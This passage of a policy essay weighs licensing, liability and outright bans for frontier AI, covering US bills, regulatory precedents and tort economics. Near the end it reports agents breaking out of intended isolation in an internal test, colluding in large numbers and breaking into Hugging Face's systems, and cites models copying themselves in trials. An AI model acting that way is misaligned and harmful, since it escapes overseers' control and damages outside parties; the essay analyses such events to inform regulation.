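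The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger is too imminent. It then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses within 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days, though the Secretary may renew it with a new finding.

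These deadlines make the power much narrower than a licence, which keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it. The weak point is that courts generally may not review a provisional order before it becomes final, and the Secretary may appoint the officer who conducts the hearing. A developer could lose 45 days, a long time in this industry, before an independent judge looked at the evidence. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether that would have prevented the export restrictions in June depends on the ground the government would have given for them.

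Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But it excludes incidents in structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. A separate bill to ban superintelligence has its own permit system.

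The Senate's version is less settled. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Such a power could easily become a licence in effect, because if the government may block any release until it is satisfied with the proof, the developer bears the burden of proof. The senators had published no text, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks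 stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and close, and the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the department could not act alone even if it had found an imminent risk, and that no other agency could halt a model.

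Anthropic has an obvious interest in strict limits on officials, because it would have to obey this law and the government had made it suspend its most advanced models four months earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's requirement of a judge is a real protection, but its list of dangers is more doubtful, since the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. On that wording, the draft would not cover a model that helped somebody kill hundreds of people with a nerve agent, a weapon people have already used. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

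By the start of December Congress had passed none of these proposals. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws. Cruz said he hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for legislation, but its scope and timing to be uncertain because of divided government.

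### The case for approval in advance

Governments usually regulate after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think waiting for a disaster could be fatal with AI that humans do not control, because people may not be able to recover. They want developers to make the case for a model's safety before training starts, and to release it only when the government can assure the public that it is safe. The argument is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release, so the licence is the last chance to stop the model.

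Licensing also gives developers a reason to disclose what only they know. A developer knows what its tests found, what its engineers worry about and which tests it decided not to run. It gains by keeping this to itself if the government has to prove danger, but if it has to prove safety, it must produce the evidence or go without permission. A legislature can get some of this information in other ways, however. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time, and would require the evaluators to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

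Those evaluators cannot easily stop a danger that is serious but not imminent. Suppose a model raises the chance of an engineered pandemic by one percentage point a year, and the pandemic would kill a million people. The model then causes 10,000 deaths a year on average. Yet a judge who has to find a near-term risk may well refuse to halt it, since the danger on any given day is tiny and nothing happens in 99 years out of 100. This is Nozick's problem of risks that are small in each case and large in total, and a power that depends on imminence handles it badly. A reviewer who decides before release can consider the risk over the model's whole life.

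### Knowledge, discretion and newcomers

Dynamists object that an official who licenses a general-purpose model, unlike one who licenses a bridge, cannot know everything people will do with it. Some uses have not been invented yet, so an official who weighs the model's benefits against its risks can see only some of the benefits. The FRONTIER Act has this defect, though not in its emergency powers. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, and evaluators must apply that test to the largest developers. Koonin thinks that formal safety tests as a condition of release are unlikely to work, because the risks are so broad, the uses so flexible and the technology so fast. He adds that medicines regulators approve discrete products with an identifiable composition, which AI models lack.

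The new office would also have many duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists them, including licensing evaluators, defining what counts as a substantial change to a model, reviewing the coverage thresholds, handling confidential reports and advising on emergency orders. A licensing agency would have most of these duties and would also have to decide whether to license each model.

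Even a well-informed official can use discretion unfairly. New York's regulators judged Vidal Sassoon by the haircuts they were used to, and licensing officials might similarly prefer the safety methods of companies they already know. They might also punish critics. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export restrictions. Whether or not the two events were connected, a developer has a reason to keep quiet if it needs permission from an administration it has quarrelled with. That weakens the criticism that Postrel's open-ended society depends on.

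In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a US arms export law that required him to get a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the question never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing scheme with proper procedural safeguards.

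Finally, a licence protects the companies that already have one. When the head of a leading company asks Congress to license his industry, as Altman did, he may be sincere, but he is also asking for a requirement that his company can meet more easily than a new rival can. Applicants need lawyers, test results and time before they have anything to sell. In Postrel's terms, competitors then need permission to criticise by example.

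### What licences have done in other fields

Medicines are the most studied case. Before 1962 an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected on safety grounds. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked the maker of the sedative thalidomide for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused birth defects in about 10,000 children in other countries and 17 in the United States, where doctors had handed out samples. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that their drugs work and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

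The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16 after the 1962 law, and he found little sign that the remaining drugs were better. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it. But the older, weaker system had already stopped thalidomide. Under that system, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. A legislature could copy this for AI by requiring developers to give notice and wait before release, which would protect people against open weights without requiring permission for every model. This would depend on having someone as willing as Kelsey was to object under pressure.

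Nuclear reactors resemble frontier AI more closely because the worst accidents harm strangers. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved new reactors for the first time since 1978. Licensing was one cause of that gap, along with high interest rates, slow growth in demand for electricity and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on an application of about 12,000 pages. It applied at the end of 2016, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor, so the system may have achieved its aim. But people burned more coal and gas during the gap in approvals, and the smoke from those fuels kills people every year. A six-year wait would matter much more for AI, since a reactor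 may run for 60 years while a frontier model may be ordinary after one or two.

A licence can fail when a company knows things the regulator does not. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and two of its pilots misled the agency about the software. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. The power to stop flights worked where advance approval had failed, but only after the deaths that approval was supposed to prevent.

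Occupational licences have the weakest record. A White House report of 2015 found that more than a quarter of American workers needed one, up from under 5% in the early 1950s. It estimated that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16%, and only two of the twelve studies it reviewed found better quality. Members of the occupation often run the licensing boards. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015. Some licensing has worked better. Economists who studied early American laws on midwives found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7 or 8%.

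Licences seem to work best where a mistake is deadly and the reviewer can recognise it, as with midwives who lacked basic training. Mistakes with frontier AI may be deadly, but it is much less certain that a reviewer could recognise a dangerous model. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a reviewer could not do so from the developer's account alone.

### Skipping the ordinary procedure

Mark and Scher expect the slowness of ordinary rulemaking to be the main obstacle to AI licensing. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it studied had taken about four years on average, and one nearly 14. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years, so a rule could be out of date by the time it took effect.

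Congress could solve this by exempting AI licensing from the usual procedure, as it has done for export controls, which are also exempt from most court review. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used that exemption to require licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and invited comments only afterwards. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The exemption let the department write the rule quickly, but it also led companies to spend four months preparing for a rule that never applied to them.

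Comments matter more in AI than in most fields because developers, academics and independent testers know things that officials don't. An agency that skips comments loses that knowledge, and outsiders lose the chance to object to wording that an incumbent suggested. A general exemption from taking comments would therefore worsen the problems that dynamists already see in licensing.

The FRONTIER Act takes a more sensible approach. It requires lasting rules to go through the ordinary procedure, with a deadline of 180 days for the main ones, and reserves the fast power for individual orders, which expire within weeks or months. Congress could treat urgent rules similarly, letting them take effect at once but lapse after, say, six months unless the agency had completed the normal process by then. Officials could still act quickly on a new danger, but an emergency measure would not become permanent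 just because nobody repealed it.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Suppose that developers plan 200 large training runs, one of which would cause a catastrophe. A licensing reviewer catches 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. On average, the reviewer blocks 0.8 dangerous runs and 19.9 safe ones, or about 25 safe runs for each dangerous one.

Let B be what society loses when the reviewer blocks a safe run, and C the cost of the catastrophe. Blocking is worthwhile if 0.8C > 19.9B, so C must be more than about 25 times B. If each blocked safe run would have been worth $1 billion, the catastrophe has to cost more than about $25 billion. If each review also costs $10 million, the threshold rises to about $27 billion.

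The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both set their limit at $1 billion in damage. To prevent a loss of that size, this reviewer would be worth having only if each blocked run cost society less than about $40 million. If an engineered pandemic killed a million people, the loss would be $10 trillion at $10 million per life, which is a little below the value American agencies use. The review would then be worthwhile even if each blocked run cost $400 billion. A licence can therefore be justified for engineered pandemics even where it would be wasteful for industrial accidents, which is a reason to limit it to pandemics.

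The result depends heavily on how rare the danger is. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, the same reviewer blocks about 125 safe runs for each dangerous one he catches. If a cheap test first narrows the 200 runs to 20 without losing the dangerous one, he blocks about 2.4 safe runs for each dangerous one he catches. B also falls if a blocked developer can fix the problem and reapply in three months, so a right to quick reconsideration may help more than a slightly better reviewer.

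A licence should also be compared with a power to stop particular models, since a legislature can adopt that power without requiring licences. Suppose the power catches only 40% of dangerous runs but wrongly stops just 1% of safe ones, or about five for each dangerous run it catches. Replacing it with the licence catches another 0.4 dangerous runs and blocks another 17.9 safe ones, or about 45 safe runs for each additional dangerous one. The licence is therefore the better choice only if a catastrophe would do more than 45 times as much harm as blocking a safe run. Someone who thinks the power would nearly always be used too late should assume it catches far fewer than 40% of dangerous runs, which makes the licence more attractive.

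For irrecoverable harm, the reviewer's misses matter more than his false alarms. He approves a dangerous run 20% of the time. Over five batches of 200 runs, each containing one dangerous run, the chance that he approves at least one dangerous run is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Licensing with this accuracy would only postpone such a disaster, and a legislature that believed in the danger would have a better reason to ban the dangerous runs outright than to license them, if it could describe them.

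## Judging liability for harm done by AI

Licensing requires an official to judge a model before anybody uses it, while liability lets a developer release a model without permission but makes it pay if the model injures somebody. Americans can already sue AI companies under tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongful injury. Legislatures therefore have to decide whether to extend this liability, limit it, or leave it to the courts.

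Liability closely resembles Postrel's model of a good rule. It is defined by the harm, so it covers methods nobody has invented yet, and it applies to start-ups and large companies alike. Because it prescribes no precautions, developers can use what they know about their own models, and newcomers can enter the market without asking permission. Companies can also write nested rules inside it, for example by agreeing who will bear the cost of an accident, as long as injured outsiders can still collect damages.

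Governments are an exception to the equal treatment. The U.S. government lets people sue it for its employees' negligence but not for their policy decisions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government had not accepted strict liability. A federal laboratory could therefore owe its victims less than a company that trained the same model.

### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Under negligence, someone who causes harm has to pay only if they took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability they have to pay even if they were careful. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Product liability applies to people who sell defective goods.

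*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares how strict liability and negligence affect someone who can spend money to make an accident less likely. If he spends x, the chance of an accident is p(x), and an accident does harm h, then the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer bears this whole cost, so the spending that is best for him is also best for society. Under negligence he pays for the harm only if he spent less than the court thinks he should have. If the court picks the best x, he will spend exactly that. But the court must work out the best level of care and find out what the injurer actually did, whereas under strict liability it needs to observe only the harm.

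Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge supports strict liability, under which the developer, who knows most about the model, decides how careful to be. Under negligence, a judge and jury decide that years later, after hearing each side's expert witnesses.

Negligence also does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity people undertake. Suppose a training run is worth $300 million to its developer, proper care costs $50 million, and even with that care the run imposes $400 million of expected harm on strangers. Under negligence, a careful developer goes ahead, because it gains $250 million and doesn't have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $150 million, so it cancels the run. Courts could treat the run itself as negligent, but Shavell explains that they mostly look at care alone, because they have trouble judging how much of an activity is too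 much.

The example supports strict liability only because the developer receives the whole benefit. If customers also gained $200 million beyond what they paid, the run would be worth $500 million and cost society $450 million, and strict liability would stop a run that should go ahead. Developers of general-purpose technology usually capture only part of its value, so strict liability could often stop worthwhile runs where the harm is moderate.

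Product liability started out closer to strict liability than it is now. When someone claims a design was defective, most American courts consider whether the seller could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, which is much of what they would consider in a negligence case. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claim over her son's suicide proceed by treating the Character.AI chatbot app as a product, at least for defects in the app as opposed to the ideas its characters expressed.

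| | Negligence | Product liability for design | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show, besides harm and its cause | The developer took too little care | A safer design was practical | Nothing more, if the activity is covered |
| Who decides how much care is enough | A court, afterwards | A court, by comparing designs | The developer, beforehand |
| Who bears harm that careful developers cause | The victim | Usually the victim | The developer |

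### Harm that the injurer cannot pay for

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a law journal the following year, identifies what should decide between liability and rules imposed in advance. Regulation does better when:

- the harm could exceed the injurer's assets;
- the injurer might escape a lawsuit;
- the regulator knows more about the risk than the injurer does.

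Administrative cost usually favours liability, because nobody has to pay for a lawsuit unless harm occurs. For frontier AI, knowledge usually favours it too, since developers know most about their own models. But intelligence agencies, for example, may know what a terrorist group still needs to build a weapon, and they can't tell every company.

Injurers with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause are a much more serious problem. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers an injurer with assets y, whom victims sue with probability q. He chooses his spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of harm and h is its size. He therefore behaves as though the harm were only as large as the amount he expects to pay if it occurs.

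If a firm worth $50 billion runs a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can't lose more than $50 billion, so even if the victims are certain to sue, its expected damages are $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. A precaution costing $200 million that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the firm only $25 million in expected damages, so the firm would refuse to pay for it.

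The gap affects the whole safety budget. Suppose that doubling the budget always halves the risk, and that the firm's best choice is then to spend $50 million, which leaves the 1-in-1,000 chance. If the firm were liable for the full trillion dollars, it would spend about $224 million, and the risk would fall to about 1 in 4,500. The extra $174 million would reduce the expected harm by about $776 million.

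Liability works better on richer firms. A company worth $500 billion would face damages equal to half the expected harm instead of a twentieth. But market value overstates what a company could pay, because its shares would collapse on news of the disaster.

Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for injurers who escape suit, so if victims win compensation in only one case out of four, courts should award four times the harm. This doesn't help when the firm can't pay even for the harm itself. In his model, it is usually best to use regulation and liability together. A regulator who can't tell which firms are riskier sets one standard for all, and liability then gives the firms that know they are riskier a reason to do more than the standard requires. But if an injurer's assets or chance of being sued are low enough, liability adds nothing to the standard.

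### Making developers pay before the catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can be repaired. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that tort law should be the main instrument for governing frontier AI because the central problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He starts with strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which courts already apply that rule.

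*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the longer argument, explains that negligence would fail because a victim would have to point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and current law does not count "don't build it" as one. Courts could instead apply strict liability under the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

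Strict liability still leaves the twentyfold gap, so Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He would have courts add them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, of a kind associated with a catastrophe that no insurer could cover. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe could leave no court to collect the money. In his companion piece, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says the aim is to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

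In the example, the firm escapes liability for $950 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same project has a 1-in-20 chance of a lesser accident that does $100 million of damage. A court could make up the difference by adding $19 billion in punitive damages to that $100 million, because a twentieth of $19 billion is $950 million. The firm could pay that. But if the lesser accident had only a 1-in-100 chance, the court would need to add $95 billion, and the firm has only $50 billion. The firm can pay enough only if lesser accidents are at least nineteen times as likely as the catastrophe.

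Weil concedes that his framework wouldn't work very well if the people running the companies expect warning shots to be rare. The framework also gives them a reason to prevent small accidents without doing much about the large one. He would therefore base the award on how much the precautions against the lesser harm also reduce the risk of the greater one. Engineers would find this hard to judge, and a jury would find it harder. Developers facing a $19 billion award would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the scheme would depend on duties to report incidents.

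American law is a further obstacle. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the example is 190 times the compensation. The Court has also said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislators could also announce the rule before the first accident, which courts can't do.

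A legislature might do better to collect the money as a tax. Shavell points out that a tax on expected harm, unlike liability, does not require the injurer to have assets as large as the harm. The firm in the example could pay $950 million before any accident. But an official would have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 chance beforehand, and a mistake in that estimate would work like a badly placed threshold.

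### Insurers as gatekeepers

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The policy would amount to a licence issued by a private company. An insurer would pay for any accident if it approved a reckless project and would lose the premium if it refused a safe one, whereas a licensing official usually loses nothing by refusing a safe project.

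In Shavell's analysis, if an insurer can see how careful its customer is, it will charge for the risk and the customer will take the right amount of care. Otherwise, it will sell only partial cover. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a 2025 response to one of Dean Ball's proposals, predicts that insurers will therefore examine a laboratory's tests sceptically. But they may prefer not to examine them at all. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Insurers price policies mostly from past claims, which don't exist for an unprecedented disaster, and a new laboratory without a record might not get a quote from any insurer.

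Nuclear power offers a precedent. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Each large plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In the worst accidents operators give up the defence that they were careful, so the rule works much like strict liability. Operators are not liable for damage above that total, and Congress decides what else to do.

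Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at the equivalent of nearly $190 billion, about twelve times the total available under the American act. The act works as a framework rule for serious accidents. It ensures that someone can pay the victims, and it gives competitors a reason to watch one another because each operator must contribute to the cost of the others' accidents. For the worst accidents, it shelters the industry from the cost of its own failures, which is something Postrel objects to. A fund of the same size would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion AI disaster.

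### Whether courts make stable rules

Ball's main objection to liability is that it is unpredictable. Ball writes that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the industry's first real standards in whatever cases happened to reach them, producing doctrine that is "fundamentally unknowable in advance". Tort law also varies from state to state. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they produce few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment had trouble getting insurance, partly because nobody could tell what courts would do. On this account, liability does not meet the requirement that people can rely on the rules for years ahead.

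Ball is right about negligence, but his objection applies much less to strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer knows exactly what its duty is, to pay for the harm it causes, even though it can't know how much a jury will award for a lost leg. Legislatures can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Ball accepts that state reforms, including caps on some damages and stricter standards for scientific evidence, have made tort law more coherent. A federal statute could settle the differences between states.

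Shavell notes that unpredictable courts may lead firms to take too much care, because they fear being wrongly found negligent. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *Litigation and Regulation* that when courts make errors, it can be efficient to replace some lawsuits with regulation. Lawsuits are also expensive. By Shavell's figures, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ball adds that a federal scheme for vaccine injuries pays about 85% of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases.

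Ball also thinks it is wrong in principle to make developers pay when customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He imagines a person in a world of apes who discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling the water. He argues that nobody would sell it if they were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence.

The comparison to a phone line is persuasive for most uses of AI, but less so for the worst. A model that guides a novice through making a pathogen gives him skill he lacked, which a phone line does not do for a fraudster. The model's developer can also watch for such requests, as Ball recommends. Ball agrees that developers must bear some of the cost of misuse. Under the arrangement he prefers, developers that earn a private certification would be protected from claims over misuse by others, but would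 remain liable for harm from their own use of a model.

His point about open models is harder to answer. A developer can always guard a model on its own servers more closely than one whose weights it has published, so he expects that courts would in effect hold open developers strictly liable under any rule. The law would be the same for everyone on paper but might still end the release of powerful open models. Lawyers also look for the defendant with the most money. When a small Chinese company launched Manus, an agent built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue over an accident, whatever its share of the blame.

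### What lawsuits did to medical implants

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case in which victims sued a wealthy supplier. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold it a polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Fearing such suits, a growing number of companies that sold materials for any kind of implant stopped selling to implant makers.

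Galasso and Luo used patents as a measure of invention. They compared implants with other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, and the gap widened over time. American implant makers also did worse than foreign ones, which could more easily buy polymers abroad, so patients had probably not simply lost trust in implants. The suppliers' patenting on polymers did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business.

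In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

Like the polymer companies, AI developers sell one general input to thousands of firms, many of them small enough to go bankrupt after an accident. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical advice could refuse to serve medical start-ups at little cost to itself, and the patients who would have benefited would never know.

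The evidence doesn't show that liability usually discourages invention. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies that found it encouraged invention on average. In one, manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. In the other, their own, medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, since doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that after lawsuits, both the companies sued and their rivals introduced fewer devices of the type involved, but the decline did not spread to other types and patenting did not slow.

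These studies suggest that who pays for harm matters a great deal. Suppliers left the implant market because they earned very little from it and could lose enormous sums over products they did not design. A company that must pay for accidents it could have prevented has a reason to invent something safer. A legislature could adapt the 1998 exemption to AI by protecting developers from liability for their customers' ordinary mistakes but not for their own.

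### Bills that would extend or limit liability

Most of the new American laws on frontier AI do not address compensation for victims. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the state seek fines for breaking the reporting rules, but neither gives an injured member of the public a new right to sue. Another California law, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI acted autonomously. It mentions AI only to keep the general law working, so Dickinson's objection to special statutes has little force against it.

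A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, came close to Weil's idea of strict liability. It would have made developers of large models pay for injuries to people who were not using the model, however careful the developer had been. Liability would have applied only if the model did something that would count as a wrong if a person did it, and the user neither intended nor foresaw it. The bill took its definition of bad conduct from ordinary law, which is much more stable than a list of dangerous capabilities. Its weakness was that it covered only large models, so an injured person's right to compensation would have depended on how much computation the developer had used.

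Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims, states and the federal government sue over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. This would settle whether AI systems are products, which the Florida judge had to decide for one app. But states could pass stronger laws, so developers would still face different rules in different states. The bill's definition of harm also includes emotional distress, which courts value very inconsistently.

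Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would reduce developers' liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish technical descriptions of the models and keep them up to date. This is defensible because a doctor can check the advice and already carries insurance. It is harder to defend when the developer knows of a fault that no doctor could detect, although the Act would not protect reckless or wilful misconduct.

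Illinois legislators considered a broader protection in 2026. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have shielded developers of frontier models from liability for events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. A developer would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety reports. The bill would have removed the incentive to take care where it was already weakest. The firm in the earlier example, facing $50 million of expected damages against $1 billion of expected harm, would have faced almost no expected damages if it was merely careless. In March 2026 the White House also recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That would not affect liability for a model that escaped during a laboratory's own tests, since no outsider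 would be using it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The case is nearly ideal for liability because the victim and developer were known, the developer could afford to pay, and the damage was limited. Even Ball wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute a developer's liability if a model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders.

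Hugging Face might still struggle to recover damages under existing law. To prove negligence, it would have to show which reasonable precaution OpenAI had omitted, and many American courts don't award damages for financial losses caused by negligence unless someone was hurt or property was damaged. The federal computer crime statute lets victims sue, but it requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend the access. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities concerns physical harm.

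A short statute on harm done by AI could copy an old common-law rule about livestock. A farmer whose cattle strayed into a neighbour's field had to pay for the crops they ate, and the neighbour did not have to prove that the fence was bad. Similarly, anyone who runs an AI system could have to pay for the damage if it enters somebody else's computers without permission. The rule would specify the act that creates liability and apply to every operator, but let each choose its own safeguards. To be fair to operators who can't inspect the software they run, it might let them recover the cost from a developer that had concealed a fault.

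Under such a rule, damages for the break-in would reflect the cost of investigating and repairing Hugging Face's systems, but not the more worrying discovery that hundreds of agents could cooperate against an outside target. If the agents had only read a few files and left the system undamaged, OpenAI might have owed almost nothing. Weil's punitive damages address this, but only if a court can estimate how much the event raises the probability of a catastrophe.

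The rule also depends on somebody having a reason to sue. If agents took $30 from each of a million people, the total would be $30 million, but no single victim would hire a lawyer over $30. A class action, in which one case covers all the victims, or a suit by a state attorney general could help if investigators traced the thefts. Tracing would be much harder if a criminal ran downloaded model weights on rented computers abroad, and courts might not be able to reach anyone who could pay.

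An AI laboratory can contribute to harm through its competitors. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a laboratory that advances the frontier and induces leading rivals to move faster and take less care. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first laboratory pay for the resulting harm.

Delay in court is a smaller problem for a company seeking its repair costs, which can wait several years for a judgment. When the harm is irrecoverable, a judgment comes too late, because the developer would have to stop before there was a victim to compensate.

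## Judging outright bans

Unlike liability, an outright ban applies before anyone is harmed, and unlike licensing, it does not need an official to judge each model. Proposed AI bans differ in what they forbid. Some would forbid an act, such as breaking into computers or making a pathogen. Others would forbid a property of a product, such as the ability to copy itself without permission. The most ambitious would forbid research aimed at building superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

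A good ban must be generic, and people must be able to tell in advance whether an action would break it. Officials should also be able to enforce it without controlling much else.

### Acts, properties and lines of research

A ban on breaking into other people's computers does well on all of this. It covers a teenager, a criminal gang or a swarm of AI agents, whatever method they use. Investigators can start from the victim's records, so they don't have to inspect companies that haven't broken into anything. Making a pathogen is harder to police because there may be no victim until it is too late, so governments also forbid the preparation, as the biological weapons ban does. AI complicates the question of what the offender knew, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A ban on the act has to bind whoever runs the agents, and legislators must decide how careless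 that person has to be before it is a crime.

Bans on a property work well when somebody can measure it. American safety rules limit the gap between the bars of a baby's cot to 2⅜ inches, which a manufacturer can check with a ruler. The ability to copy oneself is much harder to define. In 1988 Robert Morris released a small program, with no intelligence, that copied itself to about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two publicly downloadable AI models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, after the researchers gave them tools and told them to do it. A law against models "able to copy themselves" would have covered both models, although copying files on a computer you control is harmless.

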